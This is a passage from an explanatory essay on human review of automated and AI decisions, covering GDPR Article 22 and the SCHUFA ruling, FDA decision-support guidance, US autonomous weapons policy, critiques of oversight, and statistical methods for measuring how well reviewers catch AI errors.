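Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

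In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, which is that a bank could have an employee sign each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

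The German court that referred the case saw that, under this argument, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score because only the lender made a decision. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because it did not have the information.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court saw a risk that companies would otherwise avoid Article 22 by treating the score as only a preparatory step. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also held Article 22 to be a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without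 having to invoke it.

The court did not say how often a lender must follow the score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Its reasoning also depended on three parties being involved, so the ruling does not settle what happens when a hospital or insurer uses its own software and reviewers. To show that its staff really decided, a lender would need evidence that they looked at other information and sometimes lent to people with poor scores.

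The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi reported that a draft from the EU's member states appeared to have dropped them (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

### Whether a doctor can review the reasons

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software can determine whether the software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support from the definition, and *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. This nonbinding guidance is for software makers, who need to know whether they are selling a device. It places no duty on doctors.

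To avoid regulation as a device, the software must meet four criteria. It may not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body, so programs that read mammograms or photographs of moles remain devices however clearly their output is explained. It must work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement. The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on it.

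The FDA recommends that software makers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. The screen should also warn of missing or unexpected data. When the software recommended a blood thinner for the woman with atrial fibrillation, a well-designed screen might have shown that her kidney test was 14 months old, but it could not have shown the newer result, which was in a letter the software had never processed.

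The FDA does not accept that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. A program that estimates the risk of a heart attack or similar event over the coming years may qualify for lenient treatment, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours remains a device. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings, which leaves makers with some uncertainty.

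The guidance is more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. A single recommendation saves the doctor from reading a list of unsuitable drugs, but it also gives the doctor less reason to consider alternatives, which the software has already ruled out.

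The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends and discloses. Some makers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but the FDA does not generally ask for proof that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. If the software meets all four criteria, the agency does not review it as a device, which makes the doctor's review more important.

### Human judgement over the use of force

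The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which binds the department's own developers and commanders. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures to switch functions on and off.

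In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, so a person does not have to approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and when to use a defensive system that then fires at incoming missiles by itself, since requiring approval for each missile could get the crew killed.

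The same flexibility makes the rule hard to apply to a list of recommended targets. The directive concerns weapon systems, and it is unclear how far it applies to software such as Maven, which helps people choose what to strike with separate weapons. Even if it does apply, "appropriate" does not settle whether 20 seconds per target is enough.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. Yet the promise of a human reviewer, he argues, makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, because any error seems to have a remedy. Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify the choice, provide evidence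 that the proposed oversight works, and get approval from the public or its representatives.

The objection fits the FDA's fourth criterion quite well, since the software is exempt from regulation as a device partly because a doctor is expected to review its output. It fits Article 14 less well because the AI Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after a provider has met them. Whether oversight becomes an excuse for weak testing will depend on how strictly regulators enforce those other requirements.

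A reviewer can also protect the organisation from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas this person protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching television on a phone. US investigators faulted both the driver and Uber, whose system did not do enough to make sure that the driver was watching the road. Uber had assigned one person to the kind of long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge had warned about. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

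Regulators have accepted much of this criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns that relying on people as the final safeguard "risks legitimizing defective and controversial systems". It recommends institutional review before deployment, much as Green does, and outright bans on systems that violate fundamental rights. Where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, it suggests that organisations treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

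Unlike Green, the EDPS focuses on how to make review work. It adopts four conditions from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the recommendation, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the job.

Formal authority to change a decision has little effect if managers punish people for using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits, staff had targets for the number of debt notices, and many processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

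Reviewers' intentions matter even when nobody is under that kind of pressure. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

These examples show some ways review can fail, but a hospital or bank can't use them to determine whether its own reviewers are succeeding. The EDPS says there is an urgent need for standard measures of how well reviewers perform.

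### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the person alone.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 35 of the errors (70 per cent) but also overturns 95 of the 950 correct answers (10 per cent). The number of errors rises from 50 to 110 (15 missed and 95 new), so the review fails the first criterion, although a 70 per cent catch rate would impress most people.

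If this person would have made 150 errors without the AI, the same review easily meets the second criterion. The person makes fewer errors with the AI than without it, even though their review has made the AI's answers worse.

To find the break-even point, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns. After review, the error rate is

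e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

This is lower than e only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, which means (1 − e)w < ec, or

w < c × e / (1 − e).

In the example, the limit is 0.7 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 3.7 per cent, so the reviewer does net harm by overturning more than 35 of the 950 correct answers. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 per cent, the limit falls to 0.7 per cent, or seven of 990 correct answers. Review that helped before a software update can therefore do net harm after it, even if the reviewer works as before.

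The first criterion is easy to meet when the AI is bad. In the last part of Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, where the AI was always wrong, doctors working with it easily met the first criterion but failed the second. A hospital would be safer requiring both, so that review must beat the AI and leave patients no worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

### Skill and readiness to override

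The reviewer in the example may be good at spotting errors but too ready to act on a suspicion. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s for problems such as watching a radar screen, separates the ability to spot errors from the readiness to act. Here, a hit means overriding a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm means overriding a right one.

The standard measure of skill is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

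where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who overrides at random has a d′ of zero. The reviewer in the example has a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, so d′ = 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8.

A second quantity, the threshold, is how suspicious the reviewer must be before overriding the AI. Suppose the same person, with the same skill, overrides only when nearly sure. At the threshold that leaves the fewest errors, they catch only 23 per cent of the AI's errors but overturn just 0.6 per cent of its correct answers, so the total falls from 50 errors to about 44. Training this person to spot more errors might help, but asking them to override less often would help immediately.

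That advice assumes that all errors are equally serious. Suppose the AI's errors are missed infections, each ten times as harmful as the needless test that follows a wrongful override. The original reviewer then prevents 350 units of harm and causes 95, so a manager who counted only errors would be wrong to tell the reviewer to stop overriding the AI. The best threshold for these stakes gives a hit rate of 71 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, almost exactly the reviewer's existing rates.

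These calculations assume that reviewers' suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. Real reviewers will not fit this pattern exactly, and they cannot adjust their thresholds precisely. Hit and false-alarm rates are still worth reporting separately, because a single accuracy figure cannot show which of them needs to change.

### What an override log can show

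Organisations often count how many recommendations their reviewers override, because the software records overrides automatically. The table uses the same 1,000 cases and 50 AI errors to show how little can be learned from this count.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches every error and spoils nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
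| Overrides 50 cases at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| The reviewer in the example | 130 | 35 | 95 | 110 |
| The same reviewer, overriding only when nearly sure | 17 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 44 |

A perfect reviewer and a random one can both override 5 per cent of recommendations, so the override rate alone doesn't show how well someone reviews. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. In the other 5 per cent, officers might have been correcting the system's worst mistakes, overriding it more or less at random, or doing something in between. Even an override rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent, that nobody reads the cases or, as in some Polish job centres, that managers don't allow changes.

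A low override rate can still matter legally. If a bank's staff almost never depart from a credit score, that is evidence that the bank draws strongly on it, whether or not the score is accurate.

The log becomes much more useful once someone finds out which overrides were right. Review changes the AI's answer only when the reviewer overrides it, so only the overrides can make the results better or worse. For yes-or-no decisions where both kinds of error are equally serious, review improves on the AI if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 35 of 130 were right, or 27 per cent.

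Checking only the overrides also makes the test much smaller. To show that the cautious reviewer improves on the AI by comparing reviewed cases with unreviewed ones, a hospital would need about 18,000 of each for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically clear result. If it checks only the overrides, it needs about 55 of them, which the reviewer would produce in roughly 3,200 cases.

Estimating how many errors the reviewer accepted requires checking a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides. Testing the second criterion also requires people to judge some cases without the AI.

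Sometimes the right answer never becomes known. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, does not learn whether the customer would have repaid it. Other answers take years. The Swedish mammogram trial needed at least two years of follow-up, so a hospital that deleted its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months could not have repeated it. A useful log also records the reviewer's first opinion, if they gave one before seeing the recommendation, the time they spent, and their reason for any override.

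### Planting errors

An organisation that cannot wait to find out whether its reviewers were right can create test cases where it already knows the answer. Airports do this with threat image projection. While a screener examines X-rays of real luggage, the software occasionally and without warning inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into one of them. Afterwards it shows the screener whether they found the planted item, and records the result.

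The EDPS recommends the technique to keep people attentive when real threats are rare, because it gives them regular feedback during hours of uneventful watching. It also lets the airport measure a hit rate, which it couldn't do from real bombs alone because they are far too rare. False alarms are easy to count too, since staff can open a suspicious bag to check.

An insurer could similarly plant wrong refusals among the claims its reviewers see, and a hospital could plant wrong doses. If reviewers catch 21 of 30 planted errors, the estimated hit rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 83 per cent. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63 to 76 per cent. A reviewer who checks 60 cases a day, one of them planted, would take 200 working days to see 200 planted errors. A team of ten would take 20 days, but the result would measure the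 team's overall hit rate rather than any one member's.

Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble real ones. A refusal with the wrong patient's name is easy to create and spot, so a test full of such errors would make reviewers look better than they are. Errors that have survived a wide search are harder to imitate because they look right on the measure the software used to choose them. The best source of realistic errors is probably the organisation's own past mistakes, especially those that earlier reviewers approved.

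Reviewers' test results also depend on how often errors appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A training course in which half of the recommendations are wrong could therefore lead a hospital to greatly overestimate how well its doctors perform on the ward.

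Planting many errors in daily work can cause the opposite problem, because reviewers who expect a trap may lower their threshold for overriding and reject good recommendations. At an airport, this usually leads to a few minutes' delay and an unnecessary bag search, but in a hospital it may delay a treatment that the patient needs. Anyone who plants errors should therefore also count wrongful overrides and compare them with the break-even rate.

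A hospital also has to prevent a planted error from reaching a patient. If a doctor accepts a planted overdose, the software must cancel it before a nurse can act on the prescription. If the cancellation fails, the patient could die. The hospital can avoid this danger by testing doctors on old cases in a separate session, but doctors who know that no patient is waiting may check more or less carefully than usual.
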